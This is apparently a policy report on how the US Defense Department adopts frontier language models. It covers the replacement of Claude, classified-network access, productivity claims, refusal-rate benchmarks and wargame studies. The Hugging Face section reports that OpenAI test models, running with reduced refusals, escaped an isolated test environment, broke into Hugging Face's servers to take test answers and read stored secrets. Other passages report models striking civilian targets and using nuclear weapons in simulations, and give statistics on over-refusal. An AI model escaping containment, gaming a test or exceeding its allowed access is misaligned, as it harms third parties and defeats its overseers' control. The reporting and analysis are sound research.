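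Michael said the Department signed so many agreements because relying on one supplier had been "irresponsible". He later argued, without mentioning the dispute, that if the Department had depended on a single model and that model had fallen behind its competitors, troops would have been stuck with it. Kahn, who called the agreements "long overdue", added that people who can compare several models' answers learn sooner that the systems behave differently.

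### Moving off Claude

Replacing Claude took much longer than announcing its replacements. In mid-March, while US forces were using Anthropic's products in operations in Iran, Stanley said it would take more than a month even to begin the change, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Removing the model was easier than reworking everything that others had built around it, Scientific American explained. Instructions that one model follows well can produce poor answers from another, so each workflow needs testing again. The difficulty of replacing Claude shows why Hegseth's January strategy had called for systems with parts that the Department could swap at commercial speed.

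In early June the Department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the move was complete. He said all the work on Maven and Palantir's other systems had switched "months ago" and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He did not say whether he was counting systems, users or contracts. If he and Stanley were both right, Maven changed models between late April and July.

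Michael's remarks also show that ChatGPT and Grok replaced Claude. He said Maven users who had seen newer versions of ChatGPT "liked it a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both of them". Both models were therefore available to at least some Maven users by September. His comparison is weaker evidence of quality, because he led the Department's side of the dispute and gave no test results.

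The migration seems to have finished in early October. The Korean news report *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) relayed a BBC story of 5 October that the Department had stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other products. The original plan was to finish by the end of August, but Claude was part of too many systems. This account is second-hand, but it fits Michael's forecast to within a few days.

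The National Security Agency (NSA), which belongs to the Department, may be an exception. In May, Breaking Defense noted reports that it was using Anthropic's Mythos, then an unreleased model with a reputation for strong hacking skills, despite the ban. Trump's June memorandum lets agencies keep otherwise barred suppliers for up to a year at a time, for purposes that include testing and sharing threat intelligence, so the NSA could lawfully continue. It is unclear whether the October stop covered the NSA's use of Mythos.

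A district judge ruled against the Department in August, but an appeals court upheld the blacklisting on 25 September, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The Department took about seven months to remove one company's model from its classified systems, even though the defence secretary was pressing for it and other suppliers were ready to step in. Those seven months are a better guide to how quickly these networks change than the 30-day target.

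### General access on SIPRNet and JWICS

On 22 September Mazol, Michael's deputy, gave the clearest statement of what comes next. "We're going to proliferate frontier models", he said, on the secret network, on JWICS and in special access programmes as well as on the unclassified network. He gave no dates, and officials do not appear to have announced since then that a general portal has opened at any classified level.

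Maven users get a model inside one application, next to the data for one kind of work, and the people who run the application decide where the model appears. A portal on SIPRNet would instead let any account holder ask a model about anything classified up to secret. It would probably add many more users than Maven has, and many more kinds of use, so it would matter more for spillover than another supplier joining Maven.

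Special access programmes will probably be the last to get the models. Each programme deliberately admits few people, and a model that drew on several programmes' files could reveal one programme to members of another. A separate installation for each programme is the safest option, but it is expensive for a small group.

### What isolation from the internet changes

SIPRNet and JWICS have no open connection to the internet. OpenAI can update public ChatGPT by replacing the model on its own servers, and users get the new one with their next message. On an isolated network, somebody has to bring in the new weights and the software that runs them, install them on dedicated machines and get them through that network's approvals. Gemini's same-day release in May was on the unclassified portal, so it doesn't show that Google could release a model as quickly for secret work. A model on a classified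 network is likely to be older than the one its users have on their phones, but how much older is not public.

Isolation also removes some of a model's tools. Gemini on GenAI.mil can use Google Search, but a model on JWICS cannot search the live web, so it has only its training and what users or connected databases provide. Those databases may well be better than the web for an intelligence analyst, but the unclassified version could give a better answer to someone who needs a current public regulation or a recent software manual.

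Suppliers also find it harder to monitor how their models are used on isolated networks. A company can usually search the public's conversations with its chatbot for signs of misuse or recurring faults, but it does not automatically receive conversations from an isolated network. OpenAI has said that employees with clearances will stay involved in its classified service, which may let the company see some of how it is used. How much the other suppliers can see is not public, and some may see nothing.

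People outside the company and the Department see even less. Fudan University's review says secrecy clauses may stop companies from disclosing how the military has set up their models or whether anyone has adjusted the safety filters. Even some members of Congress struggle to get the technical details. The Department can keep its own full records, which should be fairly easy on a closed network with named accounts, but it may not do so for every classified model.

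Computing power is the hardest of these limits to remove. Frontier models run on large numbers of specialised chips. A commercial provider can shift work between data centres when demand rises, but a secret network can use only its own machines. In September Stanley was worried about capacity across the whole Department and, he said, "industry writ large", but the shortage is likely to be worse on classified networks. His remedy, matching the model's size to the job, could mean smaller models, limits on use or fewer accounts on those networks.

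The government's main response is to build more secure computing capacity. In January, Hegseth promised to invest in computing "from datacenters to the edge", which includes equipment in the field, and to help set technical standards for new secure data centres. In June, Trump gave officials 90 days to draw up a roadmap that should include new high-security AI computing facilities and a test range for national security uses. The roadmap was due on 3 September, but Trump did not require anyone to publish it. Building the facilities would take far longer than 90 days and depends on money from Congress.

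Marcuse argues instead that the Department should give up its government-only data centres and find secure ways to use ordinary commercial ones. He writes that military demand for tokens, the small units of text that models process, "vastly outstrips even optimistic scenarios for future government supply". He adds that government-only centres are easy targets in a war and compete with the civilian economy for chips and electricity.

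The argument about scarcity is persuasive, and Stanley's remarks support it. But Google sells commercial cloud services and would gain from the change. Marcuse also does not explain how shared equipment could meet the rules for secret data, which require dedicated infrastructure. Someone would have to show that encryption and access controls can protect secrets as well as physical separation does, and the Department would have to agree. Until then, expanding classified use will require more dedicated equipment.

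### What is not public

| Where | Frontier models in use | Users |
|---|---|---|
| GenAI.mil, unclassified | Gemini, ChatGPT, Grok | At least 1.7 million have tried it |
| Maven, classified | ChatGPT and Grok; Claude until mid-2026 | More than 100,000 for the whole system |
| General access on SIPRNet | None announced | Unknown |
| General access on JWICS | None announced | Unknown |
| Special access programmes | None announced | Unknown |

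Officials have not said which model versions run on classified networks. Michael spoke of "newer versions" of ChatGPT on Maven, which could mean models released that month or in the spring. Without version numbers, outsiders cannot check whether the Department meets its 30-day target on those networks, or compare the models available to secret-level users with those the public can buy.

The number of people who can use a language model on each classified network is also unknown, and so is the number who do. Maven's total does not separate secret from top secret users, or people who query a model from people who look at a map. The number of people with clearances would not help much either, because a clearance does not come with an account.

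The price of using the models on classified networks is not public. The May announcement did not disclose how much the eight companies would receive, "if anything", as Breaking Defense put it. The 2025 contracts with four AI companies set only spending ceilings and do not show what the Department spends at each classification level. The hardware may cost more than the model fees, and its cost could be spread across cloud contracts, Palantir's contracts and classified budgets.

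## Does wide access improve the work?

GenAI.mil probably saves many of its users some time on drafting and summarising. Nobody outside the Department knows how much, or whether the work is as good as before. Officials have described individual cases of enormous savings, while trials in civilian government found modest ones.

### The Department's claims

The most quoted figure comes from Michael's June talk at the Hudson Institute. He said that someone who has to report to Congress every year could load the source papers into a model and get a draft in five hours, instead of using 200 hours of staff time. According to DefenseScoop, he was imitating a typical user's reaction to the portal. He did not name a report or say that anyone had timed one.

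His two numbers may not cover the same work. In the Pentagon, "staffing" a document usually includes collecting contributions from other offices and getting them to agree to the text. Five hours sounds like the time needed for a first draft. If so, most of the checking and negotiating would still have to be done.

Even if the claim is accurate, the saving is small for an organisation of this size. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a Government Accountability Office count of about 1,400 required reports in 2020, up from 500 in 2000. Saving 195 hours on each report would free about 273,000 hours a year, the work of roughly 130 full-time employees out of three million. The case for giving everyone access therefore has to depend on a great many people each saving a little time.

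Glassman, the deputy assistant secretary, told a similar story in April. He had told a short-staffed team to write its report to Congress with GenAI.mil and "do the best you can". About a week later the team told him it was their best report in five years. He did not identify the report, and the praise came from the team that wrote it. But the department had recently lost staff through a resignation programme, and in an understaffed office the realistic alternative to an AI-assisted report may be a late or thin one.

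Nine writers finished the XVIII Airborne Corps exercise order in six weeks instead of the usual six to nine months. This case is more specific, since the Department named the unit and the product. Those figures are calendar time, though, and normal planning includes long waits for meetings and decisions, so a small team with a firm deadline might have beaten the usual time without any model. The writers may also have had unusual help. Collins (2026), in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*, reports that the Department placed technical experts inside the same corps to build AI into its work, and that they cut some tasks "from days to minutes".

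Other official claims are too vague to assess. In June CDAO wrote that staff were "cutting many tasks from months to days", but it didn't name any of the tasks. In February the War Department announced that the portal was "already accelerating operational tempo" and had been available 100 percent of the time since launch. Only the availability figure is a measurement, and it doesn't show whether the portal's answers are correct.

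Constantin noted in June that the Department had disclosed no error rates, accuracy figures or internal assessment of the portal's output. Neither these nor a controlled comparison of staff with and without the tools appears to have been published since. Constantin considers errors in this kind of paperwork fairly low-risk, because a human reviewer can catch a misquoted statistic. But whether reviewers catch errors depends on how much time they have. Someone who gets a report in five hours has not read everything a team would have read in 200, so they will find it harder to notice what the model left out.

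Glassman told DefenseScoop that there would not necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for the gains, and compared the task to measuring what offices gained when they replaced typewriters with PCs. A department-wide total would be hard to calculate, but the Department could easily have run a fair test on a few tasks by opening the portal to randomly chosen offices a month before the rest and comparing their work. Instead, it invited everyone on the same day, which left no comparison group. It could still run this kind of test on new features, such as the next agent tool. The Navy has at least started an "AI Efficiency Challenge" with a four-step method for documenting gains, according to a summary published alongside Collins's article.

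### Army units in exercises

The most detailed accounts come from Army units, which do not always name the software they used. In April 2026, officers of the 3rd Brigade, 101st Airborne Division, took AI tools to the Joint Readiness Training Center in Louisiana, where the Army holds some of its most realistic mock battles. The brigade had already trained language models on military doctrine and given each staff section its own bot.

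Colonel Ryan Bell, the brigade's commander, described the results in Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026). His staff could send a warning order, which tells units to start preparing, less than half an hour after orders arrived from division headquarters. Battalions had their defensive orders 72 hours ahead of time. They used the extra days to rehearse and build more obstacles, and the defence held against three simulated chemical attacks. The brigade also used AI to process more than 25,000 reports from drones and other sources in ten days.

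In an account for West Point's Modern War Institute, three of the brigade's staff officers described the drafting process. The staff talked through the plan for twenty minutes while software transcribed them. Thirty minutes later, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of a brigade order in the correct format. The model arranges what the officers have already worked out aloud, so a reviewer can compare the draft with what they said.

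In the U.S. Army's *1st Armored Division employs AI to sharpen combat edge*, the division's logistics chief similarly claims that AI-written first drafts of operation orders save about five days of preparation.

These accounts are better evidence than Michael's remark because they describe a real task and, in the brigade's case, what happened afterwards, but they have no comparison group. Bell's brigade had spent a year preparing, and a brigade that had spent a year improving its order-writing by other means might also have been faster. The Army could check this at fairly low cost, because it sends one brigade after another to the same centre to fight the same opposing force. It could compare how quickly units with and without AI issue orders, and how many mistakes the orders contain.

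An Army War College article, *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fight*, compares generative AI today with the early days of tanks and aircraft. It warns that, without methodical study, early claims of war-winning effects are likely to mislead practitioners.

### Trials in civilian government

Britain has published more careful evidence than the Pentagon, though it covers older tools. From October to December 2024, the Government Digital Service gave 20,000 civil servants in 12 organisations Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs. Users estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, according to the service's 2025 report, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*. The trial had no comparison group.

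Twenty-six minutes is about 5 percent of an eight-hour day, a much smaller gain than the fortyfold speed-up in Michael's example. But if the half a million people who reportedly use GenAI.mil nearly every day each saved that much time, the total would equal the work of about 27,000 full-time employees, or just under 1 percent of the workforce. That is about two hundred times the most the Department could save on reports to Congress.

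The UK's Department for Business and Trade studied its own 1,000 Copilot licences over the same three months and published the results in August 2025. Its evaluators also watched some staff do set tasks with and without the tool. Copilot users summarised reports and wrote emails faster and better, though they saved very little time on emails. They made slides about seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse. They analysed data in Excel more slowly and less accurately than colleagues without Copilot. The evaluators found no robust evidence that the time savings had raised productivity, but they had not designed the study mainly to measure this.

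Models have improved a great deal since 2024, and current ones would probably do much better in Excel. The differences between tasks are still a reason for caution, because Pentagon officials mostly describe drafting and summarising, where Copilot did best. The average benefit across everything staff do with GenAI.mil is probably smaller.

People can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, timed 16 experienced programmers on 246 tasks and randomly allowed or barred AI on each one. Afterwards the programmers believed AI had made them 20 percent faster, when it had actually made them 19 percent slower. Programmers with current tools may well be faster, but the study still shows how wrong people can be about their own speed. Users tend to remember how quickly the draft appeared and forget the time they spent rewording the request and correcting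 the answer. They also do not see the time a colleague later spends finding a mistake.

Self-reports can miss benefits too. The staff of Bell's brigade might have reported saving a few hours on an order, but the larger gain went to the battalions, which got days to prepare. Other people use the time they save to improve the document, and would truthfully report that the work took just as long.

Small time savings also do not automatically increase output. Rogelberg cites Goldman Sachs research in which AI saved workers up to an hour a day, but productivity rose modestly or not at all. The analysts blamed low adoption. Another likely reason is that people cannot easily use 26 minutes scattered across a day, especially when their work depends on someone else's approval.

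### What users say

The Department launched GenAI.mil with little guidance. DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here*, published nine days after the launch, cited sources who said they had received no comprehensive guide or formal training, only a ban on uploading personal data. A senior enlisted Air Force leader decided not to use the portal until somebody told him which workflows it was for. Michael said in June that policies were "written out clearly", so the guidance had presumably improved by then.

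Early opinions of the quality varied. A senior Army official called Gemini one of the better models the military had received, if not the best. A reservist found its 60-day training plans acceptable, though they lacked the proper doctrinal terms and contained some "AI slop". A defence official said people were "furious" that the portal could do less than NIPRGPT, the Air Force chatbot it replaced. The official also said that Gemini drew on stored web pages by default, which was "catastrophic for accuracy", and that untrained users would not know to look for the setting that turned this off. Google had presented looking things up as a way to make answers more reliable. Both could be right, since web pages help with questions about current events but can introduce errors into a document that should follow one official manual.

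An infantry corporal was more enthusiastic. He wrote an outline of his company's standard operating procedures, told the model what to include, and got back points he had not considered. He then gave feedback to his superiors and received "a lot of kudos". This is one man's account of his own success, but it is the clearest public example of the portal helping a junior person do work that normally falls to someone more senior. The Department wants this kind of benefit, which is also the start of the spillover that concerns critics.

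By spring the portal had more features, but some worked badly. Silas Schaeffer, a contractor for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed it in DefenseScoop's *Improved but incomplete*. He built an agent that wrote a news brief every morning, but it could not email the brief, even to him. Agents also could not reach internal files on SharePoint. The portal often failed when he asked for a formatted document, and it could not produce spreadsheets, so users copied text out and built them by hand. It also kept no memory between conversations. Ten minutes of copying and reformatting may cancel most of the time the model saved.

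In September a US official told Vincent that, with a personal Claude subscription at home, they could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed GenAI.mil's lack of an API, agents and email access, not its models. The twelvefold difference is another self-report, and probably describes tasks that suit Claude well. Using a personal account this way is also a security problem if the work involves government information.

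Schaeffer's review contradicts part of this, since he wrote that the portal had recently gained an agent builder and an API. His review must date from before late May, because the newest models he mentions are older than the one Google added on 19 May. Staff were already building agents in April, and military trainers were still teaching sailors to build them in late July. The official was therefore wrong to say in September that GenAI.mil had no agents, unless the official meant agents that can act inside email and other systems, which Schaeffer could not build either.

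The evidence about the API is less clear. It existed in the spring, but Schaeffer reported that connections often failed. By September the Department may have withdrawn it or limited it to certain teams, or the official may not have known about it. ChatGPT may also have caused some confusion, since it had launched on the portal only ten days earlier with few features.

Another official at the same conference called the technology imperfect but refused to look at any work that staff had not put through AI at least once. The aim was to make people learn. Such orders also raise usage figures whether or not the work improves.

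### From paperwork to planning

Officials from OpenAI and the Department told Nextgov that they do not want people to use GenAI.mil's models for combat. But the Department's announcement of the military version of ChatGPT lists planning first among the document-heavy work it supports. Within days of GenAI.mil's launch, troops were using it to help write orders. Some wondered whether they should also use it to assess the safety of a rifle range or analyze the weather for a drone flight.

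A model can draft a plan for moving trucks or a plan for an attack. Bell's staff used AI to analyse the mission and write orders, but not to develop courses of action, the alternative plans from which a commander chooses. He said language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space", but he thought they could help test a plan that people had made. An experienced brigade staff can keep to that division of work, but a small or tired one might be more tempted to ask the model for the plan itself.

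In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested how ordinary commercial models make such choices. In each simulation, one model played six fictional countries facing an air conflict. On each of 14 turns, every country chose up to three actions from a list of 30, which ranged from diplomacy to air strikes. Another model summarised the results before the next turn. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models, ten set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East.

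Fifteen of the 30 actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on civilian ones such as hospitals and refugee camps, and five on "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations. Attacking a purely civilian target violates the laws of war, but attacking a dual-use target can be lawful, depending on its military value and the likely harm. Drinkall gave each civilian and dual-use strike an expected number of civilian deaths, based on three real attacks of that kind, ranging from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city.

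| Model | Runs with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run | Expected deaths per strike, early to late turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 | 24.9 to 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 | 13.4 to 22.0 |
| Gemini-2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 | 12.5 to 23.3 |

All three models attacked civilian targets in some runs, and all chose more harmful strikes as the crisis went on. The region made little difference to civilian strikes. Only LLaMA and Gemini differed by a statistically reliable margin in the number of civilian strikes, although GPT-4o was clearly less likely than LLaMA to make any.

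The models did, however, hit civilian targets less often than chance would predict. In each run, six countries could take three actions on each of 14 turns, or 252 in total. A program choosing at random would have hit civilian targets about 42 times, compared with fewer than four for LLaMA. Half the available actions were strikes, which may have pushed the models towards violence, as Drinkall acknowledges. The study also had no human players, so it cannot show whether officers would have done better in the same game.

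A model playing a country also differs greatly from one that drafts a document for a staff officer, who would presumably notice a plan to bomb a hospital. Strikes on dual-use targets are a less obvious risk, because a model could list a railway station among several reasonable-looking targets and a hurried reader might accept it without asking how many civilians would be inside.

Drinkall argues that choosing a model for military planning means choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. On GenAI.mil, individual users make that choice whenever they pick Gemini, ChatGPT or Grok, and they probably base it on speed or writing style.

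The models on the portal are newer than those in the study, and suppliers have modified them for the Department. Newer models are not necessarily more restrained. In early 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 simulated nuclear crises against one another, and at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 percent of them. Payne's game was about nuclear escalation, so it cannot show whether these models would attack fewer hospitals than GPT-4o did. Drinkall published the prompts and the full list of actions, so the Department could give the same test to the versions its staff use and, for comparison, to its own officers.

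## Who gets which model, and what will it refuse to do?

Everyone on GenAI.mil can use the same three chatbots. Elsewhere in government, smaller groups use models that handle more sensitive data or are better at hacking, and some officials have reportedly used a model that the public could not buy. The Department does not appear to have published how often any of its models refuses a request, so the best evidence on refusals comes from tests of the ordinary commercial versions.

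### The tiers, from widest to narrowest

| Tier | Users | Data | Tools | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat on GenAI.mil | About 3 million eligible; at least 1.7 million have tried it | Up to CUI | Chat, files, projects, saved instructions | Suppliers' safeguards apply; rates unpublished |
| Agents and programming access on GenAI.mil | Any portal user for agents; unclear for the API | Up to CUI | Tasks in several steps, with few links to email or internal files | Probably as in chat |
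| Models on classified networks | More than 100,000 on Maven, though some may never use its language models | Secret and top secret | Maven's own data and functions | Unknown |
| Military-tuned models | Unknown | Depends on where a unit runs them | Vary | 29 to 97 percent on one set of difficult questions |
| Models and abilities withheld from the public | Reportedly the NSA and the civilian cyber agency CISA; users whom the suppliers have vetted | Government code at CISA; otherwise unknown | Finding and exploiting software flaws | Presumably fewer for vetted users; details unpublished |

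The chat tools differ slightly by supplier. Vincent reports that ChatGPT users can save instructions for repetitive jobs such as filling in travel forms. Lopez reports that Grok users can choose between automatic, fast and expert modes and can store "reusable playbooks" for colleagues. Officials do not want people to use any of these models for combat, but there is no public evidence that the models would refuse. OpenAI told Nextgov that ChatGPT is poorly suited to combat because it needs a connection and a great deal of computing power.

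Refusals may work differently for agents. An agent can complete three steps of a job and refuse the fourth. It can also carry out a series of harmless-looking steps that add up to a task a model would have refused as a single request. Officials have not said whether the portal's filters check the whole task or one step at a time.

On classified networks, staff are more likely to ask about targets and weapons, so a refusal there could disrupt their work more. OpenAI runs its own safety software in its classified service but has not published what the software blocks. The suppliers' contracts also restrict some uses, but they bind the Department as a whole rather than stopping an individual user, as a refusal does.

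Military-tuned models have had further training or different settings for military work, often so that they refuse fewer requests. It is unclear whether ChatGPT Mil, the portal's version of ChatGPT, is one of them. The Department of War calls it "tailored to warfighter needs", and a defence official told Nextgov that it was separate from the commercial model, but the official was talking about protecting data. OpenAI may have changed only where the model runs. The clearer examples are smaller, such as the bots that the 101st Airborne's brigade trained on doctrine and the products of the company EdgeRunner AI.

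### Why a civilian model refuses military questions

AI companies add most refusals late in a model's training. After the model has learned from a vast amount of text, they train it on examples of dangerous requests paired with suitable replies, or reward it for replies that people prefer. The model learns to decline similar requests. Many companies also run a separate filter that blocks some questions and answers, even when the model would not have refused.

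A commercial chatbot usually cannot confirm who is typing. A combat engineer who wants to find roadside bombs may ask how insurgents hide them, and someone who wants to hide one may ask in the same words. It makes sense for a public product to refuse both, because very few of its customers are combat engineers and one bad answer could get people killed.

The balance is different on a portal where every user has a government login and many have jobs that involve weapons. Refusing the engineer now has a real downside, and the person asking is much less likely to be a criminal. Some risk remains, because a few of three million people will have bad intentions and others will lose control of their accounts.

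### 221 questions from Army veterans

In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (March 2026), FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues report what they believe is the first test of how often models refuse military questions. They argue that a model "must not refuse to answer" a legitimate question from a soldier. All 20 authors work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models and would benefit if buyers decided that ordinary models refuse too much.

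US Army veterans wrote the 221 questions without help from AI. The main author had served in the Special Forces for 20 years. The veterans looked for questions that were realistic, common and likely to make a model refuse. The researchers then put the questions to 31 public models and three military ones.

Software searched each reply for phrases such as "I can't", and a second AI model classified the replies that contained one. A reply counted as a refusal if the tested model declined for safety or policy reasons, and as a deflection if it offered only generalities or changed the subject. The researchers counted blank replies separately because those probably came from a filter outside the model. Some of their results are below.

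| Model | Answered | Deflected | Refused | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 6.2% | 25.8% | 1.4% |
| EdgeRunner Medium (military) | 63.7% | 2.1% | 33.8% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 58.1% | 0.3% | 41.6% | 0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 6.5% | 33.5% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4% | 3.0% | 54.6% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 16.6% | 0.2% | 83.3% | 0% |
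| MiniMax M2 | 8.7% | 21.3% | 69.7% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 0.6% | 95.2% | 0% |
| EdgeRunner 20B (military) | 3.0% | 0.3% | 96.7% | 0% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 1.8% | 0% | 98.2% | 0% |

Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the highest refusal rate, at 98.2 percent. Deflection rates ranged from 0 to 21.3 percent, and the Chinese model MiniMax M2 had the highest. The veterans picked questions that they expected models to refuse, so these results don't show how often models refuse military work in general. Someone summarising a leave policy on GenAI.mil would presumably see far fewer refusals, perhaps none.

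Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered 47 percent of the questions and GPT-5.2 only 4 percent. Yet the Department removed Claude because Anthropic wanted to restrict its use, and brought in ChatGPT as one of the replacements. A supplier's position on contracts is evidently a poor guide to how its public models respond to soldiers. The military versions of both models may behave quite differently.

A single setting can also change how often a model refuses. Grok 4.1 Fast refused twice as often when it reasoned before answering. Grok's users on the portal can choose between fast and expert modes, so two people with the same account type might ask the same question and only one get an answer. That depends on whether the government's version behaves like the public one, which nobody has reported.

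Training a model for military work does not necessarily make it more willing to answer. EdgeRunner built its 20B model from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which refused 97.0 percent of the questions. After the extra training, the model still refused 96.7 percent. EdgeRunner Medium refused about a third, but the company built it from a different model and did not report how often that model, Mistral Small 3.2, refused. The lower rate could therefore have come from either company's training. The third military model, a copy of EdgeRunner 20B that the researchers altered to refuse less, still refused 29 percent.

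Refusal rates also depend heavily on wording. The researchers had AI models write 1,500 variations on the veterans' questions, and all 34 models refused these less often than the originals. GPT-5.2's refusal rate fell from 95 to 81 percent and DeepSeek R1's from 26 to 9. The ranking of the models barely changed, so the comparisons between them are more reliable than any one percentage.

The study does not measure whether the answers were correct. It probably also undercounts deflections, because a reply that avoided the question without using one of the listed phrases would have counted as an answer. Three different AI judges agreed with one another at least 98.6 percent of the time, but FitzGerald and colleagues had not yet checked the judges against human-labelled replies.

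### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, refusals hindered people responding to a real attack on Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an AI agent that entered its servers through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and spread to several internal systems over a weekend. The company found no sign that the intruder had tampered with the models or datasets that the public uses.

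Staff had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the attack. They first tried commercial frontier models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and malicious code. Staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with freely available weights, on the company's own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen credentials in the log never left the company's systems.

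At that point Hugging Face did not know who was behind the attack. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the attack came from a group of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. The company had been testing how well the models could exploit software flaws. To measure their full ability, it had reduced their refusals and left off the filters it uses on its public products.

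The test environment gave the models no direct internet access. They found a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied the environment with program packages, and used the flaw to reach the internet. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, broke in and took them. OpenAI concluded that the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test.

OpenAI's fuller report in August showed how much the models had accessed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they had run their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI admitted that it could have reacted sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta reported that their models had also hacked real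 systems during testing.

The models that broke in were running with reduced refusals, while the defenders faced full-strength filters. Even so, Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other companies to have a capable model ready to run on their own machines before an attack. Hugging Face had the hardware and expertise to do this within days, but many hospitals or small military bases would not have them.

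It is unknown whether normal safeguards would have stopped OpenAI's models. The models might have refused to attack at all, but the test was meant to find out what they could do without refusals, so OpenAI was relying on a test environment it had described as "highly isolated" to contain them. Containment also matters for GenAI.mil. Before a model joins the portal, the NSA looks for ways that an attacker could get into its environment or the model could get out, a former official told Nextgov.

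A network defender who pasted an attack log into GenAI.mil could run into the same filters that Hugging Face's staff did. The Department has not disclosed whether it asked the suppliers to relax those filters for network defense.

### Verified access for defenders

*The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (Ondrejka, 2026) proposes giving the full-strength tools to qualified defenders, including staff at federal agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and contractors with clearances. The system would verify each person's identity and log everything they did, and it could admit new people quickly during a major attack. Within those limits, a named defender would have "unfettered use of the capability".

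Ondrejka is chief technology officer of Onebrief, which sells planning software to military commands, and acknowledges that the company has a commercial interest in the access rules. Ondrejka argues that attackers use stolen accounts, leaked models or foreign software, while American defenders have to work through procurement and authorisation. Ondrejka also argues that if the approved tools refuse questions defenders need to ask, defenders will use other tools, as Hugging Face's staff did.

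The suppliers already run smaller schemes of this kind, such as OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which security teams can apply to join. OpenAI added Hugging Face after the break-in, too late to help with the first analysis. Vetting a team only after an attack is not much use, so the emergency admission that Ondrejka wants may be the most valuable part of the proposal.

Ondrejka also concedes the main objection, which is that the skill that lets a defender reconstruct an attack also lets an attacker build one. Thieves would want the credentials of verified users because models refuse fewer requests from those accounts, and a model with its safety features off is "exactly what an insider would reach for". Ondrejka replies that the capability is already available through stolen accounts and unrestricted models, where nobody logs anything.

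The reply is reasonable but incomplete. Logging should discourage an employee who expects someone to read the logs, and it helps investigators afterwards. It does much less against a thief, whose actions are logged under another person's name, unless someone is watching for unusual behaviour as it happens. The number of people admitted also matters, because a few thousand specialists are far easier to vet and watch than GenAI.mil's three million eligible users, most of whom have no need to analyse malicious code.

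Ondrejka's proposal that the United States fund freely downloadable models conflicts with the logging. Networks cut off from the internet need models that run on their own hardware, and the best downloadable ones increasingly come from China, so Ondrejka wants American alternatives. An agency could still log its own staff's use of such a model, but anyone else could download it and use it with no log.

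Ondrejka suggests measuring how long an authorised defender waits for the best tool and how often models refuse approved defensive work. Ondrejka says the government does not measure the waiting time today. Both figures would be fairly easy to collect, and the refusal rate would show whether the problem at Hugging Face also affects government networks.

### Mythos and the trusted testers

Anthropic's Mythos is the best-known case of a company withholding a model from the public. Anthropic limited access because it was concerned that people would use the model to find and exploit security flaws. Axios reported in April 2026 that the NSA had used Mythos despite the ban, and the Financial Times reported in June that Anthropic had sent about six engineers to help the agency use it.

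Accounts of what the NSA does with Mythos differ, and all rely on anonymous sources. *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) presents the June story as evidence that the agency uses the model for attacks. A Ukrainian summary of the same story, *АНБ готує Anthropic Mythos для використання в кіберопераціях* (Сизов, 2026), is more careful and notes that it was unclear whether the model or the engineers were taking part in live hacking. The NSA both attacks foreign networks and protects American ones, so using the model for attack or defense would fit its mission.

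CISA, the civilian agency that helps protect federal and critical networks, was also using Mythos to scan government code for serious flaws, according to The News International's *Why the US cyber agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026). How much code it had scanned by July was unconfirmed. Scanning for defense can also reveal ways to attack, because much government software contains widely used components. The NSA, or a criminal, could use a flaw in one of them to get into someone else's network until the owner fixes it.

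On 1 September, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity. It planned to release the model broadly, rather than withhold it entirely, but to limit its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported.

Under both approaches, the supplier decides who is trustworthy. A clearance does not automatically qualify anyone, and a private security researcher without one may get access. This suits cyber defence, since most of the networks that need protecting are private. It also means a company can give a civilian researcher abilities that most military staff lack. The number of people with these abilities is not public, nor is the number of them who work for the government.

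### Early access for the government

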